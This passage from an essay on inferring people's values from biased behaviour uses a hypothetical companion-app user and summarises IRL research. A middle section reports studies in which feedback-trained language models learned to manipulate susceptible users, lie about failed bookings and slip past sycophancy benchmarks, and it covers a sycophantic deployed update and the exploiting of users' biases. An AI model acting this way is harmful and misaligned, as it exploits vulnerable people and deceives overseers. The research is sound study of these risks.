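The algorithm considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, discount rate and noise level, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. It then uses Bayes' theorem to infer all of these characteristics together, whereas Ramachandran and Amir used it to infer only the reward function. In one test, a walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for people being inconsistent over time inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

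Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants who already had evidence that the walker preferred the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. In the second, 71 participants without that evidence wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned plain preferences or false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, and the model also ranked these above temptation. In the third, 50 participants saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café.

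The match between 54% and 59% is less impressive than it looks, because the reported margin of 7 points either way includes an even split. Still, about half the participants concluded that the walker preferred the place it chose less often, which no method that treats the most frequent choice as the favourite would conclude. The experiments also can't show that the participants or the model were right about anyone's preferences, since the walkers were imaginary. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

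*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a biased user of an online platform who has an impulsive side, system 1, and a far-sighted side, system 2. If an item hooks system 1, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the platform, taking into account what system 1 will do there.

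If the items are a companion app's replies, let v be the average value of a reply to system 2 while it still wants more, and W what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each reply, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. Each reply hooks system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. Then, as long as the user opens the app,

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

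expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the part after she would have liked to stop. The table shows four versions of an app with W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Version | q | p | Replies per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
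| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of six replies, but one is twice as good for the user as the other. A developer who sees only session length can't tell them apart, even if they want only the user's happiness. If the developer keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.71. Above that, a visit does more harm than good, so system 2 stops opening the app and use falls from 7.5 replies to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

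In their model, the user's benefit can rise with p before it falls if the more tempting replies are also more valuable. A developer therefore needs to know how temptation and value are related in the app's own content. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of other data could help with this.

They openly state their normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Without this assumption, their formula for the user's benefit could not be said to measure benefit. The model leaves out how past use can change what a person enjoys later, which matters for addiction.

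### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so an alternative is to learn the planner from data as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people were rational, short-sighted, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, overconfident or underconfident. Each of these six types had one version with random noise and one without.

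Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model how a person plans. Given a grid and a reward function, the network predicted what the person would do. Because of the results just described, they had to add some assumption, and they tried two. In the first method, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with the person's reward function provided, then used it to infer the reward functions for another 1,000. In the second, they provided no reward functions, but first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted it from there. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way on every grid.

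The table gives the reward a system would collect by acting on what each method inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how well each method predicted the noise-free rational person's moves on new grids. High scores in that column are hard to reach because several moves are often equally good.

| Method | Reward, average of all types | Reward, rational person | Moves predicted, rational person |
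|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. With no assumption about the planner, the network predicted behaviour better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. A developer who judged models of Ana by how well they predicted her next evening would have chosen this method.

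The two methods with an added assumption did better on average than assuming optimality or Boltzmann rationality, but the neural network reduced their accuracy. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed rationality, they recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward for the rational person. They also recovered 96.1% for the noise-free naive person, even though the assumption was wrong, compared with 91.1% from learning the planner with known rewards. When the naive person also made random errors, the exact calculation recovered only 47.7%, while the learned planner recovered 98.5%. Shah and colleagues concluded that developers would need to combine learning with known biases for the foreseeable future. Better networks may have reduced the loss of accuracy since 2019, but they wouldn't make the version that learns from scratch work.

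To use the method with known rewards for Ana, the developer would need some situations where they already know what she wants. For instance, she might have told the app that she wants to catch the 8:10 bus. The app could learn from her missed buses how she falls short of her aims, and then assume that she falls short in the same way with phone calls. That is a big assumption, as Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

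### When an approximate model is good enough

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much different wrong assumptions about a person's planning impair reward inference. They modelled biases by changing one part of the standard equation for solving an MDP at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, changing the rewards produces loss aversion, and changing the discounting produces several kinds of short-sightedness. They simulated people with each bias in small random MDPs and tried to recover the reward function with the right model of the person's planning and with wrong ones.

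Treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing and keeping the prior. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, Ana's ten evenings lowered the probability that she prefers calling from 50% to 3%. If she does prefer calling but is present-biased, the developer is now 97% confident in the wrong answer, and more evenings will only raise that confidence.

The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact, however. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed only noise. The same is true in Ana's case. Suppose the developer knows how much a chat is worth to her and how much she dislikes dialling, and infers the value of the next day from her evening choices using an assumed b.

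| Assumed b | Inferred value of the next day | Long-run advantage of calling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 1.61 | −1.39 |
| 0.7 | 2.31 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3.23 | +0.23 |
| 0.32 (correct) | 5.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.07 | +5.07 |

Any assumed b below about 0.54 leads to the right conclusion, that calling is better for her. The estimated size of the advantage depends heavily on the b assumed, which matters if the app has to weigh a call against something else, such as an early night.

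Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another also did little harm in the simulations, but confusing less similar biases can do a lot of harm. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student's error was underestimating the work, but a model that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A system acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

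Chan and colleagues found that a biased person's values can be easier to infer than a rational person's, provided that the observer has the right model of how the person makes choices. In a driving simulation, observing a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the uncertainty about her reward function, while observing one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none. The far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever she cared about, but the short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

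Ana's present bias is informative in the same way. A rational Ana would make the same choice on the evening as a day ahead, so both choices would reveal only the total value of a call compared with a chat. If the observer knows that b is 0.32, the difference between the present-biased Ana's two choices also shows how much of that total comes tonight rather than tomorrow. A developer would need an accurate value for b to use this, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality requires precise models. They tested only simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function to check the inferences against.

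### How much error the standard models tolerate

Simulations test only the errors that researchers choose to include. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically which errors each standard model is robust to. They suppose that an algorithm with unlimited data assumes one planner while the person has another, and ask whether the learned reward function still leads to the right decisions. Their weaker criterion is that it has the same optimal policies as the true reward function, and their stronger criterion is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

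| Assumed planner | Same optimal policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person's most likely action in each state is the best one | Only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | A condition with no simple description holds | Only the noise level is wrong |

The result for Boltzmann rationality allows a person's errors to follow any pattern, as long as she sometimes tries every action and, in each situation, chooses the best action more often than any other. Commuters choosing a route probably meet this condition. Ana, who is present-biased, doesn't, because she usually chats when calling would be better for her. The guarantee therefore covers people who mostly do what is best by their own standards, who are also the people who least need an assistant's help.

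Skalse and Abate also prove that an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor, γ, or the wrong transition probabilities can't guarantee even the right optimal policies, whichever of the three models it uses. The same is true of most other plausible models of behaviour. They find the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. But the theorem is about getting the optimal policies exactly right, and they expect a nearly correct γ to usually lead to nearly correct decisions.

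Two other papers examine how wrong the learned reward function is, rather than whether it is right, and they reach different conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify assumptions under which the error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If these assumptions hold, every improvement in that model lowers the maximum error in the inferred values. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward function.

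Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about how to measure the distance between two reward functions. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers directly. By that measure, a reward function that puts a call 0.01 above a chat is almost the same as one that puts it 0.01 below, even though the first leads to recommending the call and the second the chat. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge distance without changing any recommendation. Skalse and Abate use the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier, which depends on how the two reward functions rank policies. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits best, which is rarely true, and that many of Hong and colleagues' results need a condition on the shape of the likelihood that may not hold in practice.

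The objections are fair, but the result for Ana's single choice is much as Hong and colleagues would hope. Assuming b = 0.37 instead of 0.32 lowers the inferred value of the next day by about 0.6 and leaves the advice unchanged. A tiny error in b reverses the advice only when the two options are nearly equal, and then she loses little by following it. Long sequences of choices are riskier because a small error in the model can expose large hidden rewards, as in the example of the friend who moves away.

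All these results treat the planner as fixed, but people also get better at choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. It considers learners whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and learners who settle into Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For each kind, it proves guarantees for some inference algorithms or shows that no guarantee is possible. This approach could suit someone in her first weeks with a companion app. It doesn't suit present bias, because Ana may know how good a call would be for her and still put it off for years.

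## Vulnerable users, and users whom the system changes

A vulnerable user is a person whose condition or situation makes their choices a poor guide to their interests, or makes them easy to influence. A person can have either problem without the other. Someone with severe depression may stay in bed all day, against their own interests, and be almost impossible to persuade. A contented teenager may choose sensibly when left alone and still believe whatever a friendly voice tells them. If a person's choices are misleading, the developer learns the wrong reward function. Learning the right one isn't enough when the person is easy to influence, because the system can change what they value.

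### Pessimism that looks like indifference

Suppose Ana has no present bias. As before, a chat is worth 2 to her, dialling is worth −1, and a good call is worth 5 the next day. A bad call is worth nothing. Calls to her friend go well 90% of the time, so a call is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 on average, more than a chat. But Ana is depressed and believes that calls go well only 32% of the time. She therefore expects a call to be worth −1 + 0.32 × 5 = 0.6, which is 1.4 less than a chat, so she chats on 80% of evenings.

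Asking Ana to choose a day ahead, which exposed present bias, doesn't reveal her pessimism. She expects tomorrow's call to go as badly as tonight's, so she still picks the chat 80% of the time. An algorithm that assumes she knows the true odds can fit these choices only by inferring that a good call is worth about 1.8 to her, rather than 5. Her pessimism then looks like not caring much about her friend, and an app that relied on this estimate would have no reason to encourage her to call.

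News about the friend would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose he writes that he would love to talk tonight, and Ana takes this as a guarantee that the call will go well. She then calls with probability 88% if she was pessimistic, but only 23% if she really values a good call at 1.8. The test works only if she believes the message, and a depressed person may well decide that he was being polite.

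Experience should also correct her belief, but slowly. Suppose her 32% comes from 25 remembered calls, 8 of which went well. She will rate a call as highly as a chat once her estimate reaches 60%, which takes about 23 more calls. At two calls every ten evenings, that is nearly four months, or somewhat less because she calls more often as her estimate rises. If the developer improves the app until a chat is worth 4, Ana starts out calling on about one evening in thirty. The same 23 calls could then take almost two years, so improving the app makes it harder for her to find out that she is wrong about her friend.

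Research on lonely people suggests that mistaken expectations would be only part of the explanation. *Loneliness biases social engagement decisions* reports two preregistered online studies in which a total of 6,517 participants responded to short descriptions of social situations that differed in reward, effort and threat. Lonelier participants were less likely to take part, whatever the situation. Pessimism like Ana's accounted for part of the difference, as they expected less connection and saw a higher risk of rejection. But in the researchers' model of the choices, lonelier participants were also less sensitive to social rewards and threats, and distinguished less between situations that offered a lot and those that offered little.

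An algorithm that corrected only for pessimism would therefore misread many lonely users. Their blunted response is ambiguous for the same reason as Ana's fitted preference for the app. Lonely people may care less about whether an evening is good or poor, or they may choose less carefully between good evenings and poor ones.

The situations were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the lonelier participants were wrong to expect rejection, and some may have been right. The researchers also randomly primed participants to be optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and the link between loneliness and avoidance didn't depend on the priming. A few encouraging words from an app are therefore unlikely to be enough to overcome that avoidance.

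Depression can also reduce pleasure itself, a symptom called anhedonia. If a good call really would bring Ana only 1.8 this month, the algorithm's estimate is correct, but it reflects what she values while ill, and she hopes to get better.

### Addiction, wanting and liking

In 1988, the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that an addict can be fully rational. In their theory, past use makes a person worse off overall but makes further use more attractive. The person foresees both effects and decides that starting is still worth it. Present-biased accounts also assume that use is habit-forming, but in them people give too much weight to immediate pleasure. They start because tonight's pleasure outweighs the later harm, though they would refuse the same trade if they were choosing for next month.

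Suppose two people, Mia and Tom, try a companion app. The first evening is worth 3 to each of them. After that they are hooked, and every further evening is slightly worse than life before the app. They can quit at any time, but the first evening without it is worth −6. Both discount by γ = 0.9 per evening, so a small loss repeated every later evening adds up to 9 times its size when valued from the first evening.

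- Mia is rational, and each later evening costs her 0.2. Starting is worth 3 − 9 × 0.2 = 1.2 to her.
- Each later evening costs Tom 0.5, so starting is worth 3 − 9 × 0.5 = −1.5. But he has present bias with b = 0.5, and on the night it looks worth 3 − 0.5 × 4.5 = 0.75.

Both start using the app, and neither quits, because quitting would mean a loss of 6 tonight, which is worse than carrying on. An algorithm that sees both of them open the app every evening and assumes they are rational will infer that the app is good for both, which is true only of Mia. Tom would refuse if he had to decide today whether to install the app tomorrow, but people seldom make that decision a day ahead.

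Both theories assume that people choose by weighing costs and benefits, whether well or badly. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking challenges that assumption. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it out. They usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less. Because wanting moves people to act, a reward function fitted to their choices will mainly measure wanting.

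This matters when wanting and liking diverge. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week chatbot trial, both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The 23% mentioned earlier wanted it more but liked it less, so a reward function fitted to their wanting would have risen as their enjoyment fell. But the trial fixed how much people used the AI, so it can't show how closely their use would have followed wanting or liking if they had been free to choose.

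A developer could ask users to rate their enjoyment instead, but people can enjoy a conversation without being better off for it. In the same trial, relationship-seeking AI raised people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding AI did. That difference shrank over the month and didn't lead to better emotional or social health.

### Which Ana should the system serve?

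So far we have assumed that Ana has one reward function, even if it is hard to infer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model, a dynamic reward MDP, has a set of possible reward functions, one for each cognitive state a person could be in. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it.

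In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy content. He initially rates this at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates more of it at +100. No policy is best under both his original and his new reward function, so the designer has to decide which one counts.

The same structure fits Ana. Suppose that each evening an app can either push her or leave her alone, and that she always rates being left alone at 0. She now rates an evening of pushing at −2. After one such evening she changes, and rates further pushing at +1. If the app stops pushing, she changes back. The table shows how ten evenings of pushing rate under each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

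| Objective | Whose reward counts | Score for pushing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana as she is on each evening | +7 | Push |
| Final | Ana as she is at the end | +10 | Push |
| Initial | Ana as she was at the start | −20 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Ana as she would have been without the app | −20 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Ana on each evening, but the app may not alter how she develops | Forbidden | Leave alone |
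| Myopic | Tonight's Ana, for tonight only | −2 on the first evening | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Whichever Ana the designer considers right | −20 or +10 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana, none of whom may do worse than with no action | Forbidden | Leave alone |

The same numbers could describe harmful or helpful influence. The app might be making itself hard to leave until Ana prefers it to people, in which case the real-time and final objectives reward harmful influence. Or it might be nagging a withdrawn Ana to ring her friend, which she hates at first and is glad of afterwards. The objectives that protected her in the first case would then leave her withdrawn. Carroll and colleagues note that influence can look desirable in a different scenario with the same mathematics, so the right objective may not be identifiable from the model alone.

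Some of the cautious objectives can also permit harm. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer fitted its reward function to a user, Charlie, while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot optimises that initial reward, it will encourage those patterns even though Charlie might otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward function later may not help, because the chatbot may already have entrenched the views he reports.

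An assistant that optimises for a person's initial reward can even drive them into a life they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition keeps him a poet indefinitely.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. In Ana's case, pushing scores below zero over two evenings, zero over three and above zero over four or more, so a short horizon prevents it. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that a real-time objective rewards permanently changing a person once the horizon is long enough, if the changed person would on average be more satisfied than the unchanged one could ever be. But a short horizon encourages other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the user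 trust the system less later.

IRL still requires this choice. An app that keeps refitting Ana's reward function as she uses the app optimises something close to the real-time objective, while an app that fits it only once optimises the initial objective. Carroll and colleagues class work that corrects for biases, such as that of Evans and colleagues, under the privileged objective, because it treats one of the person's reward functions as correct from the start.

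The examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and every way of changing it, which no real designer does. They also assume that the system has an option that counts as doing nothing. That option is hard to define for a companion app. Falling silent might be neutral for someone who installed the app yesterday, but it would distress someone who has relied on it for a year.

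People help friends whose wishes change without first settling which wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that AI systems might reach similarly acceptable compromises. In therapy and education, influencing the user may be the main reason to have the system.

### What later work adds on changing preferences

In 2024 the case rested on constructed examples and on evidence from other technologies. Since then, in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial of chatbots, the relationship-seeking versions have raised people's intention to seek AI companionship. In the separate study where people talked to the AI only once, the researchers found no such effect a month later, so the change seems to need repeated conversations. Emotional conversations also raised the intention by 7.5 points compared with conversations about policy. A reward function fitted in a user's first week could therefore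 be out of date by the fourth, partly because of the app's own effect on the user.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that we should expect users' preferences to change when an AI acts as a social partner. Recommender systems already influence what people like, but few users feel they have a relationship with one. A companion that remembers its user and adapts to them can come to seem irreplaceable, and the user's preferences then develop within that relationship. An alignment method that assumes preferences come from outside the relationship would miss this.

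Some changes in a user's preferences are harmless, and some have causes other than the system. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Ana's later choices deserve more weight than her earlier ones if they reflect more careful thought, but not if she was merely tired. The paper concludes that a developer needs to know why a preference changed, which a record of choices usually doesn't show.

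Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how AI systems change people's preferences. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to broad values, and treat every layer as something that changes as a person uses an AI system. They aim to keep these changes within acceptable bounds, for example by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated. They point out that public health campaigns already try to change what people want, as with smoking, and that many people consider this legitimate.

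This describes the withdrawn Ana better than a single reward function does, because what she wants in the moment (to avoid the call) can differ from her longer commitment (to keep the friend). But it is only a framework. Someone still has to set the bounds, and it is hard to decide how much an app may change her and in which direction.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Influence is most worrying when a system applies it selectively. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that ordinary training can produce this without anyone intending it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations that other language models, playing the users, had rated up or down.

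In the therapy setting, simulated users expressed a strong desire to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. In a more realistic version, only some users rewarded it. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

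An example shows why this happens. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of encouragement, while among the susceptible 2% of users, 50% approve of honest advice and 90% approve of encouragement. Honest advice for everyone gets 59.8% approval, and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. A model that gives encouragement only to the susceptible users, and honest advice to the rest, gets 60.6%. Training therefore favours the targeted policy, but average approval is only 0.8 percentage points higher than with honest advice for everyone, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

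Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked travel. The model trained without filtering had learned to lie about failed bookings, while the one trained with it largely stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip.

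Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and no real person took part. The experiments show an incentive but don't measure how often a deployed model would act on it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small fraction of real users giving feedback in this way is enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

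Later evidence makes that assumption more plausible. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes training chatbots on signals from their users and focuses on a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The heart was chosen partly because it correlates with retention and engagement, which is a weak reason to use it in a companion app.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a deployed case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The flattery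 was widespread enough for people to notice quickly, but a model that flattered only one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real conversations. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over value judgements, or result in actions that don't fit the user's own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, and such signs generally went with a higher risk of distortion.

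In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The training in Williams and colleagues' experiments exploited this pattern in simulation, and here it appears in real ratings. This isn't evidence that Claude had learned to target anyone, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. One conversation in 300 is a sixth of the 2% in the simulations, though the two figures count different things. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened at smaller fractions.

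Some users reported regret after sending messages that the AI had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". This regret would be valuable evidence for an algorithm that infers values, but users usually feel it after they have given their rating.

### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

To infer what a biased Ana values, the developer needs a model of her biases, and can use the same model to help or exploit her. Suppose the developer knows that she has present bias with b = 0.32. The app can help by asking her on Monday to arrange Tuesday's call. It can also offer her an extra feature tonight, worth 2 to her, and bill her next month. She will accept any price up to 2 / 0.32 = 6.25, about three times what the feature is worth to her. An app designed to keep the pessimistic Ana using it would only have to remind her of the last time nobody answered.

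*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours learning individual preferences, but acknowledges that a model that understands a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them. Over time, it could also shift the person's preferences towards whatever suits its operator, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

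Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, tried to measure the danger in a simulated recommender system. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and tries to get them to watch it to the end. Five features of a video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five to their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video and their weaknesses, then

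chance of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100Δ_R².

Anything else the user might do has a value of 0, so watching is worthwhile only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. When the system had information about both the users' preferences and their weaknesses, users watched its videos about 77% of the time, with an average value to them of about −2.4. They watched only 46% of the time when the system always picked the video closest to their preferences, but the value was about +3.

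The negative value follows from the formulas. A 77% chance of watching corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. The system treats the two kinds of feature alike, so roughly half of this, 0.13, is distance from the user's preferences. That is just over the limit of 0.1, so the typical video is slightly worse than doing something else.

This result depends on the 10 in the formula for value, which is how much better a perfectly matched video is than the user's alternatives. Neither system uses that number to choose videos, so the effect of changing it is easy to work out.

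| Value of a perfectly matched video | System that knows preferences and weaknesses | System that serves preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Gorman and Armstrong's choice) | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| 20 | +5.3 | +7.6 |
| 30 | +13.0 | +12.2 |

At 20, the exploitative system does the user some good, though less than the other system. Above about 27 it does more good than the other, because it gets people to watch more often and almost any video is better than what they would otherwise be doing. The model could therefore rank manipulation higher for someone with nothing else to do in the evening. Gorman and Armstrong note that the model treats the exploitation itself as harmless, whereas real people may suffer from it or from suspecting it. Including that harm would weaken the case for the exploitative system.

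A system that knew only users' preferences was as good at getting videos watched as one that knew only their weaknesses, because both kinds of feature affect watching in the same way in the model. In reality, one may be much easier to exploit than the other. The model also generates the features at random, so tempting videos are no better or worse than others. Kleinberg and colleagues' work suggests that the relationship between temptation and value matters a great deal.

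The systems behind the 77% and 46% figures have different goals, so comparing them also doesn't show how much of the danger comes from what a system knows about the user. To measure that, we have to compare systems that all try to get videos watched. Among these, the one that knew only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but it kept learning from what the user watched, picked up their weaknesses, and drifted towards the same −2.4. If a system with a bad objective can learn a user's weaknesses from their behaviour, withholding that knowledge only delays the harm.

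Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour. This conflicts with the previous section, where knowing the bias made behaviour informative. Their model supports the narrower claim that a description of someone's weaknesses is dangerous in a system whose objective is to hold that person's attention. A developer could reduce the risk by using the model of biases only to estimate what Ana values, and withholding it from the program that decides what to say to her. That program would also have to stop learning from how long she stays.

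### What the observer has to record

Even a well-intentioned observer needs a lot of data. To tell whether Ana is pessimistic or doesn't care about her friend, the app has to know what she believed about a call and how it went. It also has to observe her in different circumstances to tell whether she dislikes calls or dislikes being connected, which can take years. Most of this happens outside the app, so the developer would want access to her phone records, messages, location and sleep data. These records would also include information about her friend, who hasn't consented to its use.

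Deleting the raw data afterwards doesn't remove the privacy problem, because the inferred model is itself sensitive. A file recording that Ana values her friend but expects rejection, and that she gives little weight to the future, amounts to an informal psychological assessment. An insurer or advertiser could use it without seeing any of her messages.

Companion apps are well placed to collect such data, and the features that make people attached to them also make the data easier to collect. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with disclosing personal information at 68.2 out of 100 on average, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. Relationship-seeking AI raised comfort with disclosure by about 2.5 points. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed policy, and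 by the fourth week the gap had grown to 9 points.

Stricter privacy limits what researchers can learn. Sharma and colleagues analysed only single conversations for privacy reasons. They usually couldn't see what a user valued or did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. An IRL algorithm under the same restriction couldn't connect Ana's chat tonight with her call on Thursday.

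Asking for Ana's consent is necessary but not sufficient, because her biases can affect that choice too. Suppose sharing her records makes tonight's conversation better by 1 and exposes her to later harm worth 2 on average. With b = 0.32, she weighs the harm as 0.64, so she would probably agree tonight. If she decided today about sharing them tomorrow, she would probably refuse.

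## What counts as a person's values, and what asking can add to watching

Ana would agree to share her records tonight but refuse tomorrow, and a developer who wants to respect her values has to decide which answer to follow. The same problem arises if she opens the app every night but tells it about once a week that she wishes she could stop. An algorithm could try to infer any of four things, each with different implications for her.

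| Target | Main evidence | What the app should do |
|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | She comes back every night | Carry on as before |
| What she says she wants | Her remarks about stopping | Help her leave |
| What she would want if informed and calm | Decisions she makes in advance or on reflection | Probably help her leave |
| What is good for her | Her loneliness, health and friendships some months later | Depends on what replaces the app |

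A user's nightly visits to an app may reflect habit, or having no one else to talk to. What she says isn't necessarily more reliable, since she might say she wants to stop only because a colleague laughed at her for using the app. Nobody can observe what she would want if she were informed and calm, and that may depend on which facts she learns and in what order.

The fourth target requires a theory of well-being, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. If well-being consists of pleasant experiences, the app may be good for Ana. But if friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, the app may be bad for her even on evenings she enjoys. What is good for her can also differ from what she would calmly choose, for instance if she knowingly gave up her evenings to care for a sick parent.

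Standard IRL aims at the first target. Algorithms that correct for biases aim at the third, which their developers usually hope matches the fourth. Behaviour alone can't show which choices are mistakes, so the developer has to get that information from another source or assume it.

### Ranking options when choices conflict

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assess welfare from inconsistent choices without claiming to know anyone's hidden preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they separate a person's options from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day or which option comes first on a list. One option counts as better for her than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. If her choices conflict, the two options stay unranked.

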